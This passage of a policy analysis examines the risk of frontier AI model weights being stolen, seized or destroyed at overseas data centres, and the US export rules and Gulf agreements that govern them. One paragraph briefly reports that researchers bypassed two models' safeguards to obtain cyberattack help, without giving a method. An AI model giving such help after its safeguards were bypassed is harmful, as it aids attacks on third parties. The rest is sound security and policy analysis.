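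Some critics also fear that a few vetted people, or the government that vets them, would control the most powerful models. Employees could lose their jobs because of their nationality or family ties, and a dissenter might look like a security risk. The danger is greatest if the people in charge are exempt from the rules. But strict controls could also restrain those people. If every change to a model needs a second person's approval and leaves a record, a chief executive would find it hard to alter the model secretly for personal use. This works only if the second person can refuse without being fired.

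## How keeping weights abroad changes the risk

Developers run closed models in other countries partly to give users there quicker answers, and partly because some countries can connect new data centres to power sooner. This puts the weights on another government's territory, often near local people the developer knows little about. The added risk of theft depends on the arrangement, which can be anything from an encrypted backup to a working copy in a foreign ministry.

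### Five questions about a foreign site

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, asks which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. Answering that for a particular site takes five separate questions:

1. Where do the machines stand?
2. Who owns the building?
3. Who operates the machines?
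4. Who holds the encryption keys?
5. Whose law binds each of these people and companies?

The answers often involve different countries. An American cloud company might rent a hall from a local telephone company, hire local technicians and keep the keys in Virginia. The landlord and the technicians then answer mainly to the host state, while the cloud company answers to both governments. American law applies to American companies abroad, and under the CLOUD Act of 2018 US authorities can demand data that such a company controls, wherever the machines are. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out that a local data centre keeps data in the host country but doesn't necessarily put them beyond the reach of the operator's home government.

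The Korea Times opinion piece *Who controls data controls the future* (2026) argues that a country can store its citizens' data at home and still lose control of that data if someone else owns the machines. A developer has a similar problem when it owns the weights but not the machines that hold them.

The risk depends on more than which country hosts the weights. Even within the Gulf, projects vary significantly in how much operational control the Americans have and how clear the rules are, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

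### Five ways to keep weights abroad

In each of these cases the machines stand in the host country, whose law applies to the building and everyone in it.

| Case | Owner of the building | Operator | Holder of the keys | Readable weights on site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted backup | A storage company | The storage company | The developer, at home | None |
| Site serving users in an allied country | An American cloud company | The same company | The developer or the cloud company | In memory while the model runs |
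| Rented hall | A company owned by or close to the host state | The developer or an American partner | The developer or its partner | In memory while the model runs |
| Frontier training cluster | Varies | The developer, with many engineers | The developer, with constant use on site | Finished and unfinished versions |
| Offline copy for a foreign government | The government | The government | The government | The whole model |

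The backup is the safest because it is encrypted and the developer keeps the key at home. The storage company's staff could copy the disks, and the host government could seize them, but neither could read the weights without stealing the key. The backup is therefore about as safe as an encrypted one in the developer's own country.

A site abroad must decrypt the weights to serve users. A developer that holds the keys at home can withhold the weights from a machine that fails attestation, but the keys no longer protect the weights once a machine has decrypted them. Confidential computing helps protect them after that, but it is weakest against someone with physical access to the hardware.

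Laws in customers' countries can make it hard to avoid keeping weights abroad. War on the Rocks notes that Saudi and Emirati rules already leaned towards keeping data in the country, especially for government and regulated industries. Those rules concern the customers' data, but a developer that wants to process the data locally has to bring its model into the country.

The best-known plan for a rented data centre abroad is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026) lists the partners as the Emirati company G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Under the plan announced in May 2025, G42 would build the site and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease in September 2026, according to people quoted in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy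 of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

A landlord may control the doors, the power and the cameras, and could have hidden listening equipment in the walls before the tenant arrived. The tenant can hire its own guards and lock its machines in cages, but it can't easily check or replace the building.

A training cluster holds more for a thief to take than a site that only serves customers. The training program regularly saves its progress, and for a model with one trillion parameters each saved version can take up about 14 terabytes, because it includes the numbers the program uses to choose its next adjustments. A thief could take only the two terabytes of weights, or take everything and continue the training. The cluster also holds the training code, which would reveal some of the developer's methods. But a training cluster has no customers to serve,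 so the developer can limit outgoing data much more tightly.

If a developer gives a foreign government the weights and the keys, only a contract stops that government from copying the model, removing its safeguards or sharing it with a third country, and the developer has no logs to check. A rival's spies could attack the government's network instead of the developer's. A sealed device that ran the model without revealing the weights would reduce these risks, but none yet exists that could resist the strongest states.

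### People near the machines

In a late 2024 Transformer article, Yusuf Mahmood, then at RAND, said weights would be significantly harder to secure adequately if companies built abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, said in the same article that theft would be "a lot easier" for China if companies trained their models abroad. Both were giving their professional judgement rather than reporting measurements.

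Strangers can get at the hardware at home as well as abroad, though their access is part of the case that keeping weights abroad is riskier. In both places, technicians replace failed parts, electricians work on the power supply, and equipment passes through local customs and warehouses before it arrives. American developers rent machines from cloud companies, which employ contractors, and the bribed engineer in the earlier example could work in Ohio. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres inside the United States are also becoming more valuable targets for physical attacks.

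Who operates the data centre probably affects the risk more than which country it is in. An American cloud company can apply the same rules on visitors and supervision in Finland as in Virginia. If a company from the host country owns the building, the developer has to trust people it can't dismiss. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, considers cloud services generally more secure than sales of hardware alone, and recommends that the US government favour American-operated services for countries that aren't close allies.

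### What a host state can demand

A host state can obtain the weights without breaking in, by serving a legal order on the operator, threatening to withdraw a permit or quietly approaching a technician whose family lives nearby. Brookings warns that even close allies may have powers to compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate. It describes these powers only in general terms and plans to map them country by country.

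A government that wanted weights could demand a change to the software that protects them. According to press reports, in early 2025 Britain, one of America's closest allies, secretly ordered Apple to create a way into customers' encrypted backups. The order concerned the design of the security system, not one suspect's files. Apple then withdrew its strongest form of backup encryption from British users.

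Keeping the decryption keys at home is a good defence against some kinds of pressure. Local employees can't hand over a key they have never had, and the developer can destroy the key or refuse to release it. The defence is weaker while the model is running, because officials could order a technician to attach a device to a machine that already holds decrypted weights. They could also put pressure on the company, which may have billions of dollars invested in the site.

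A host state has reasons not to steal weights. If caught, it would probably lose access to American chips, and foreign companies would hesitate to build there again. *Silicon Sandstorms*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was seeking to build in the Gulf, has called fears about partners there "naïve". A ChinaTalk writer who was deeply uncomfortable with the Gulf agreements still thought that a deal could place many data centres in the region without giving up the control that matters most. That writer was mainly concerned with access to chips, which is easier to check than whether someone has copied a file.

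The threat of losing chips deters open seizure better than it deters secret copying. The threat also weakens once a country has most of the chips it wants, or if the country expects to get good ones from China.

### Vetting and investigation

American police have no authority to search a building in another country or arrest a technician there without the host government's help. American records also contain less about foreign job applicants. The host government could run background checks, but these would offer little protection if that government were itself trying to plant a spy.

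Linwei Ding's theft took place entirely at an American company in the United States. The location did little to prevent the theft, but it allowed prosecutors to gather evidence and put him on trial. If he had worked in a country unwilling to extradite him, he might never have faced a jury.

Pilz argues that the United States would also have less intelligence capability abroad to investigate and prevent theft. That seems right for police work but is less clear for spying. American law gives intelligence agencies more freedom to monitor foreigners overseas than to monitor people inside the United States. An ally's security service may also help, and would know its own country better than American agencies do. Pilz's claim is therefore strongest when the host country has capable security services and doesn't share what they find.

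### A rival's access

China may find it easier to recruit people or tamper with equipment in a country where its companies are already established. *The Neglected Security Gaps in the Global Race for Sovereign AI* (Lee, 2025) raises this concern about American plans in the UAE, which is in a region where China has invested heavily. The Emirati company G42 also had ties to China, and told Washington it was cutting its links with Chinese suppliers. In Southeast Asia, the Baker Institute (2025), a policy institute at Rice University, finds that entities linked to China could influence power grids and 147 power plants.

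A stake in a power plant doesn't give anyone a copy of the weights. It could help a rival cut off the electricity or provide cover for agents in the area, but the agents would still have to get into the data centre. Much of the danger also comes over networks, and a hacker in Beijing can attack a server in Texas as readily as one in Abu Dhabi. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes AI data centres in general as likely targets for China and Russia.

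Host countries therefore differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the United States. Donald Trump ignored those differences on 20 November 2026, when he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres overseas. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said China "will take all of them". He didn't explain how, and he admitted that he hadn't yet told his own officials about the plan. He singled out a project in Finland, which TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* identifies as Google's $15 billion investment. Finland belongs to NATO, so the worry that a host might side with China is especially weak there.

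### What one more site adds

Nobody has published enough evidence to determine how much more dangerous foreign sites are. No theft of frontier weights from a foreign data centre has been publicly confirmed, nor has any through a break-in at an American one. Companies don't publish the number of intrusions at each site. Even if they did, a simple comparison could mislead, because a developer might keep its most valuable models at home.

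American companies have long experience abroad. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world, three of them in the Middle East, according to the Associated Press' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). This shows that running a service abroad is practical, but it provides little evidence about theft by states, which would probably stay secret.

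A hypothetical example shows what is at stake in the comparison. Suppose a developer keeps its model at ten sites at home, each with a 2% chance of theft a year, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is 18.3%. An eleventh site at home raises it to 19.9%. If the eleventh site is abroad and three times as risky, the total becomes:

**1 − 0.98¹⁰ × 0.94 ≈ 23.2%**

The foreign location accounts for 3.3 percentage points, and having an extra copy anywhere accounts for 1.6. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because one flaw in shared software could expose all eleven sites at once, which would make the new site's location less important.

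If an unreleased model exists only at the cluster where the developer trained it, moving that cluster from a home site to the foreign one would raise the risk of theft from 2% to 6%. Location therefore matters most for the training cluster, which is also where a thief would get the most.

### What building sooner is worth

Developers consider training models abroad mainly because they need power and can't always get it quickly at home. If security were the only concern, they would have little reason to do so, since a training run, unlike a chat service, doesn't benefit from being near users.

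*The Compute Coalition*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, models the finances of data centres in different countries. It estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. Even a doubling of its electricity price would cost less. The United States and the UAE come top in the paper's ranking because large projects move fastest there. A developer facing a long queue for power at home may therefore find a foreign site attractive even if it is expensive to protect.

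The earlier example of who should pay for security assumed that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the rest of its country $9 billion. If a foreign site is ready a year sooner and that is worth $500 million to the developer, the developer comes out ahead unless the site adds more than this to the chance of theft over its life:

**$500 million ÷ $1 billion = 50 percentage points**

Counting the country's losses as well, the limit is:

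**$500 million ÷ $10 billion = 5 percentage points**

A developer that decides for itself could therefore accept ten times as much added risk as would be good for its country. The limits on added risk are higher for larger sites, because a year's delay to a larger data centre costs more, and lower for sites holding models whose theft would do more harm. They don't count any benefit to the country from getting the computing power sooner.

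Some people who take the security risk seriously still support American companies building data centres abroad. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States continue to develop secure data centres with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, subject to safeguards. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy would prefer a coalition of democracies to share the building, because they doubt that any one democracy can build enough alone.

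### The drone strikes of 1 March 2026

A country with no interest in the weights can also attack a foreign site. Early on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. Another drone landed near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Fires broke out, the power went off, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage.

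The Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Banking apps, payments and food delivery stopped working, and The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services were disrupted.

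Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, but it didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

After the Iranian strikes, AWS announced on 15 September that it couldn't restore resources and data stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that customers in Bahrain also permanently lost data.

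Nobody has reported that Iran obtained any data from the strikes, or that a developer lost its weights. Destroying the machine that holds a model's weights doesn't give the attacker a copy, and the developer still has the model if it kept another copy. Weights are easy to copy, which makes them easy to replace as well as easy to steal. The day after the strikes, AWS told its customers to recover from backups in other regions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026).

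The developer can't quickly replace the computing power. The Wall Street Journal's report cites an estimate of at least $50 billion for each gigawatt of AI capacity. An unfinished training run is also vulnerable. In the earlier example, a run costing $690 million takes 145 days. If the developer sent an encrypted copy of its progress to another site every week, a strike would destroy at most seven days' work, worth about $33 million. The developer would then need another 100,000 chips to finish the run.

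A strike could still make theft easier. Firefighters and repair crews enter rooms that are normally closed to them, damaged disks may go missing, and engineers rush to copy files elsewhere. The UAE usually has strict rules about keeping data in the country, but it let some organisations move their data abroad after the attack. A developer should decide in advance who may copy weights in such an emergency, or someone could use the confusion to steal them.

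### Seizure and loss of access

Theft, destruction, seizure and loss of access require different defences, so a site that is well protected against one can still be badly exposed to another.

| Event | Does the developer still have the model? | Does anyone else have it? | Most useful preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Yes | Yes | Keeping readable weights out of reach |
| Loss of access | Yes, with another copy | No | Spare computing power elsewhere |
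| Seizure | Yes, with another copy | Possibly | Keys at home and rapid shutdown |
| Destruction | Yes, with another copy | No | Copies in other countries |

During a dispute, the host could cut off a developer's access without damaging the site, for example by cutting the network connection or revoking a permit. It could also seize the machines themselves. Just Security warned after the Gulf agreements of 2025 that the host countries could freeze payments or even try to take control of the chips. RAND's experts scored the seizure of a site by military force at only 2 out of 5 even for the strongest attackers, but a host state could send soldiers into the site without invading another country.

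Whether the host also gets the weights depends largely on how long the machines keep running in the first few minutes. If they lose power, the weights in their memory soon disappear and only encrypted files remain, but if the soldiers keep them running, specialists may have time to extract the decrypted weights. The developer could fit an alarm that shuts everything down when someone forces a door, though false alarms would occasionally interrupt the service. The alarm would have to work without the landlord's cooperation.

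### The Brookings project

The Brookings paper, published on 3 August 2026 as the start of a nine-month project on overseas data centres, discusses physical attack and long-term dependency as well as theft and the powers of host states. It argues that the danger varies with the workload, the host's alignment with the United States, and whether an American or a foreign company operates the site. It identifies particular risks at sites that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research.

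The paper sets out questions and doesn't estimate how likely any of these events is. Google builds data centres abroad, and its charitable arm, Google.org, funds the project. But Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views. Later papers are due to compare threats across countries and workloads and to propose policies, but none appears to have come out by late November 2026.

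Depending on a data centre abroad could lead to theft of the weights, or something close to it. Moving a large data centre is slow and expensive, so the host state can put pressure on a developer that relies on one. Brookings expects that a host could use this leverage in a diplomatic dispute. The host might, for instance, ask for an offline copy of the model in return for keeping the site open. A developer with enough capacity elsewhere could refuse.

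## Rules and agreements for weights held abroad

A developer can keep weights in another country, or give a host government the offline copy it asks for, only if export law allows it. The United States wrote detailed rules on this in January 2025, announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce them, and repealed them in November 2026. The terms for American weights abroad now depend mostly on contracts, chip licences and agreements between governments, and few of these are public.

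### What the Diffusion Rule controlled

The Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also contained the first American export control on model weights. The department listed weights under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. Each type of controlled product has an ECCN, which exporters use to find out whether they need a licence.

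The category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted a closed model built on open weights if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training total, whichever was higher. Any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model was exempt too.

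The last exemption allowed the threshold to rise. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. This makes sense as a defence against theft, since there would be little reason to steal such a model.

One weakness, however, was that the threshold couldn't fall below 10²⁶ operations. If methods improved about 3.2-fold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take only 10²⁵ two years later. A developer with good methods could therefore have built a model well ahead of the open ones without reaching the threshold. When the Commerce Department issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the definition. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4, released six months later, at about five times the threshold, while Claude Opus 4 could have fallen on either side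 of it.

The rule also covered weights made abroad if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American export controls. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) points out that a Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give such a model to another company in China. It is hard to see how the US government would have enforced that requirement.

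### Where closed weights could be stored

*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the public archive of AI laws AGORA, reproduces the text of the rule, which required a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country. A licence exception removed this requirement for companies if both they and their ultimate parents had their headquarters in the United States or any of 18 listed partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Finland.

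| Who would receive the weights | Where they would be stored | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company based in the US or a listed partner | The US's listed partners | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| A company based in the US or a listed partner | Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia | No licence, if the site met the security conditions |
| A company based in the US or a listed partner | China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo | Licence required |
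| A company based anywhere else | Any foreign country | Licence required, and normally refused |

Where a company was based therefore mattered more than where the machines were. OpenAI could have kept weights at a site it operated in Abu Dhabi, even if an Emirati company owned the building, but it would have needed a licence to give them to that company. The rule didn't stop developers from publishing weights, even ones they couldn't have sent to an Emirati ministry without a licence.

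The security conditions required the site to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, and pass an outside audit every year. It needed guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and its server rooms couldn't have windows. The operator had to vet everyone who could enter unescorted and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services.

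The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit the data leaving through every interface. If an interface was fast enough to let someone extract the weights within six months, it could offer only a narrow service such as answering prompts. For a two-terabyte model that means any interface with a limit above:

**2,000 gigabytes ÷ 182 days ≈ 11 gigabytes a day**

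The site in the earlier example, which sends out 20 gigabytes a day, would have had to offer only a narrow service. RAND suggests a far stricter limit for SL4, 0.27 gigabytes a day. The rule's conditions are closer to SL3, so RAND wouldn't expect them to stop a state from stealing the weights.

### Limits on training abroad

Cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to send chips to their foreign data centres if they accepted limits on what they built and did there. An American company with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed at most 70,000 in the UAE, fewer than the 100,000 in the earlier example of a training run.

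A company with this authorisation also needed permission to train a controlled model outside the group, or to train one for a customer based outside it. It could serve customers anywhere. It could also fine-tune a controlled model outside the group, using up to 25% of the original training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, that allowance would be:

**0.25 × 5 × 10²⁶ = 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations**

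That is more than the compute that brought a model under the rule. The allowance was generous because fine-tuning usually takes very little compute, but developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training. If the department had counted reinforcement learning as fine-tuning, a large part of a frontier model's development could have happened in the Gulf.

### Withdrawal, and what applies now

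Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. President Trump was visiting the Gulf that week.

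The rule remained law but went unenforced for another 18 months. The department repealed it in the regulation on remote access to chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) confirms that the repeal covers the controls on weights and the related exceptions and authorisations.

As of December 2026, no American export rule deals specifically with model weights. Closed weights probably still count as American technology under the general regulations, which restrict exports to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and some foreign military and intelligence users. A developer that wants to store weights in the UAE no longer has to meet a published security standard, unless its contracts or chip licences contain one.

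The November regulation controls chips and affects a thief only indirectly. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre abroad will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another embargoed country. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At ten copies per chip, a Chinese company with stolen weights could still rent enough chips at one site to run about 7,600 copies without the exporter needing a licence, but it would have to trust the site's operator not to look at the file.

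The regulation also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that American-based companies are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month. The law firm doubts that the department has authority over every part of the regulation, because Congress has not passed a bill that would clearly give it power over remote access.

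### The order that switched off Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could receive its Fable and Mythos models. The requirement applied to foreigners in every country, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter's terms. According to press reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and got unrestricted help with cyberattacks.

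Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

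The order addressed the danger that a foreign customer could use the models' abilities through the ordinary service. Nobody had reported a theft of the weights or a plan to send them to a foreign government. But Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models themselves, so it would presumably also have covered sending the weights to a foreign data centre. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.

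The department had also long advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. Advisory opinions to that effect from 2009, 2011 and 2014 were still on its website. Lutnick relied partly on a provision about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadian civilians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

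The Diffusion Rule had been far more permissive on both points. It did not restrict customers' access, and it let developers' permanent foreign employees work with the weights without a licence. The government withdrew the June order before any court ruling on it became public, so whether the government could lawfully issue another is unclear.

### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States and the UAE signed a framework for cooperation on AI in May 2025. The Commerce Department announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with room for five gigawatts of data centres, which G42 would build and American companies would operate. Stargate UAE is part of this campus. The governments said they would reserve the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and check the identity of customers.

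A regulation of July 2026 set out who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists them:

- agencies of the UAE government, including its armed forces
- eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, for 270 days

Everyone not on the list, including Anthropic, needs a licence, which the department will normally grant. G42 and Core42 will come off the list on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or the department approves them individually. Becoming a U.S. company would change which laws bind G42, but its technicians would still live in the UAE and its buildings would still be subject to Emirati law.

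The department's reasons for this treatment were mostly military. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that the department cited the UAE's status as a defence partner and its support for the American campaign against Iran. The department also cited the UAE's commitment to prevent the diversion of American technology. Such an alliance makes the UAE less likely to help China steal weights, but it is little evidence of whether Chinese spies could get into a data centre there.

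Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In November 2025 the US and Saudi governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, and the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department said the approvals depended on rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish those requirements. Humain and xAI also announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom.

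Both countries reportedly had to match their spending on AI infrastructure at home with spending in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. At the earlier estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt, a completed five-gigawatt campus would cost at least $250 billion, and matching it would bring the same amount to the United States. Some of that money might have gone there anyway, since Gulf funds were already large investors in American companies.

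The public terms of these agreements are mainly about chips. They specify who may buy the chips and include commitments to keep them from China, but not whether a developer may train a frontier model in the Gulf or what security level the weights need. The private terms may be stricter. The Diffusion Rule's conditions, by contrast, were public, so outsiders could judge whether they were adequate.

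### What Microsoft and G42 disclosed

An earlier deal also left most of its safeguards private. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about security in what Microsoft called a binding agreement, but didn't publish the text.

Smith told Reuters the following month that a later phase could involve sending model weights to the UAE. Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data centre with its own restrictions on entry. He acknowledged that the company couldn't yet encrypt weights while a model was using them, and thought a promising method was at least a year away.

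A vault of this kind would keep most of G42's staff away from the machines. It would be less useful against the UAE government, which could order the owner to open it, or against a spy among the few people with access. Smith described options rather than a finished design, so his remarks don't establish how Microsoft protects any weights it now keeps in the country.

### Whether to build at home or abroad

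American governments of both parties have argued for keeping the most important AI work at home. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology". Biden's rule allowed American companies to keep up to half of their computing power abroad. The Trump administration rejected the rule, but Trump's threat of a "tremendous tax" on overseas data centres went further than the rule had.

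The security argument is strongest for training clusters and unreleased models, and weaker for a model already on sale in dozens of countries. Keeping that model's weights only in the home country would remove some copies, but thousands of chips would still have to hold them and process requests from anywhere in the world.

Industry groups and foreign governments attacked the Diffusion Rule for other reasons. Microsoft's Brad Smith told senators that it signalled to 120 countries that they couldn't necessarily rely on America for AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia's Ned Finkle claimed the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Microsoft sells cloud services in those countries and Nvidia sells chips there, so both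 companies had money at stake.

Their main warning was that countries refused American technology would turn to China. For chips, this is not very convincing at present. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a five-gigawatt campus has room for:

**5 million kilowatts ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 million H100s**

That is about four times Huawei's expected output for 2026, and Chinese companies want those chips too, so China couldn't soon supply enough to fill the Abu Dhabi campus even if the UAE asked. The warning is more convincing when applied to models, because any country can download Kimi K3 and run it on American chips it already owns. Keeping closed weights out of a country may therefore lead it to use Chinese models without making it more dependent on Chinese hardware.

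Access to electricity is a better reason to build abroad, because waiting a year for power at home can be very expensive. Gulf money makes this easier, since it can pay for construction there and, through the matching requirement, for capacity in America. But a developer could benefit from both without sending its best model's weights to the Gulf, by moving its other work there and using the capacity this frees at home for training.

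Developers also say that local data centres serve distant users faster. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 23,000 kilometres between Abu Dhabi and Virginia takes at least 0.11 seconds. Cables don't run straight, so the real delay might be twice that. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds, so few users would notice an extra fifth of a second. The delay matters more in spoken conversation. For most written work, laws that keep customers' data in the country are a stronger reason to run the model locally.

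### What host states want

A government that builds its public services on a foreign model risks losing those services because of a dispute it has no part in. Hospitals, banks and ministries outside the United States had no say in the June order, but it cut them off for 18 days from any service they had built on Fable 5.

A host country gets only limited protection from having the data centre on its territory. American operators must obey American orders there too. The host could seize the site, but it would be left with machines the developer had locked and a model nobody would update.

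European governments had a related complaint about the Diffusion Rule, which listed only some European Union members as favoured partners. The European Commission's spokesman said EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". A country in the less favoured group would have had good reason to doubt that American supplies would continue.

A host can reduce its dependence in several ways, some much riskier for the weights than others. It can ask for a contract that promises several months' notice before a service ends, though an American company couldn't honour that promise if its government ordered an immediate stop. It can keep an open model in reserve. Or it can demand its own copy of the closed weights, which the US government couldn't shut off but the developer could no longer protect.

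An open model is probably the best backup for most public services. If open models are about seven months behind, a ministry that loses a closed model could switch to an open one roughly as good as the closed models of seven months earlier. That would be inconvenient for translating documents or answering tax questions, but hardly a disaster. An army or a cyber defence agency might find the loss of quality harder to accept.

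As a compromise for ordinary software, Microsoft promised European customers in April 2025 that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. A developer could similarly leave encrypted weights with a third country. Whoever held the key would decide when the host could use the weights, so the parties would dispute control of the key instead. Once the third country released the key, the weights would be no safer than any other offline copy.

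### Matching the work to the site

Several proposals would allow some work abroad and keep the rest at home. The Diffusion Rule treated training, storage and service to customers differently. The Institute for Progress and Carnegie proposals described earlier distinguish between sites by operator or country.

The Commerce Department considered sorting sites by size instead. Under a draft it withdrew in March 2026, a shipment of up to 1,000 GB300 chips would have qualified for quick approval. Operators of larger installations would have had to accept American inspectors, and a company with 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to invest in the United States and get security guarantees from the host government. Size is easy to check but a poor guide to the risk of theft, since a dozen or so chips can hold the most valuable weights.

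The following arrangement combines the Diffusion Rule's distinctions with the protections described earlier.

| Work | Suitable site | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training frontier models and using unreleased ones for research | At home, or in a close ally if power is short | No access for outside customers |
| Serving the best released model | An allied country, or an American-operated site elsewhere | Keys at home, attestation and limits on outgoing data |
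| Serving older or smaller closed models | Most countries outside the arms embargo | Good commercial cloud security |
| A foreign government's offline system | The government's own site | Open weights, or a model no better than them |

Once an open model matched a developer's model, that model could change rows and the developer could move it to less protected sites, as the Diffusion Rule's third exemption would have allowed. If open models lag by seven months, the strictest conditions would apply to each released model for only about that long, so host countries would lose little by waiting.

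The first row departs from the Diffusion Rule, which did not distinguish between released and unreleased models. Under that rule, an American company could have kept an unreleased model in the UAE and run thousands of copies there to do AI research, as long as the site met the security conditions. The rule would have counted this as inference rather than training, however valuable the model was to a thief.

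Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model can generate its attempts at tasks at many sites, while only the central training program changes the weights. A developer could therefore do most of the computation in the Gulf and claim that the training happened in Texas. But each site would need a new copy of the unreleased weights every few updates, so rules based on where those copies are would protect them better than rules based on where the training program runs.

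Someone would also have to check what each site was doing, because attestation couldn't show whether an approved model was answering a tourist's questions or helping to develop its successor. The operator would have to keep records of who was using the model and let an inspector see them.
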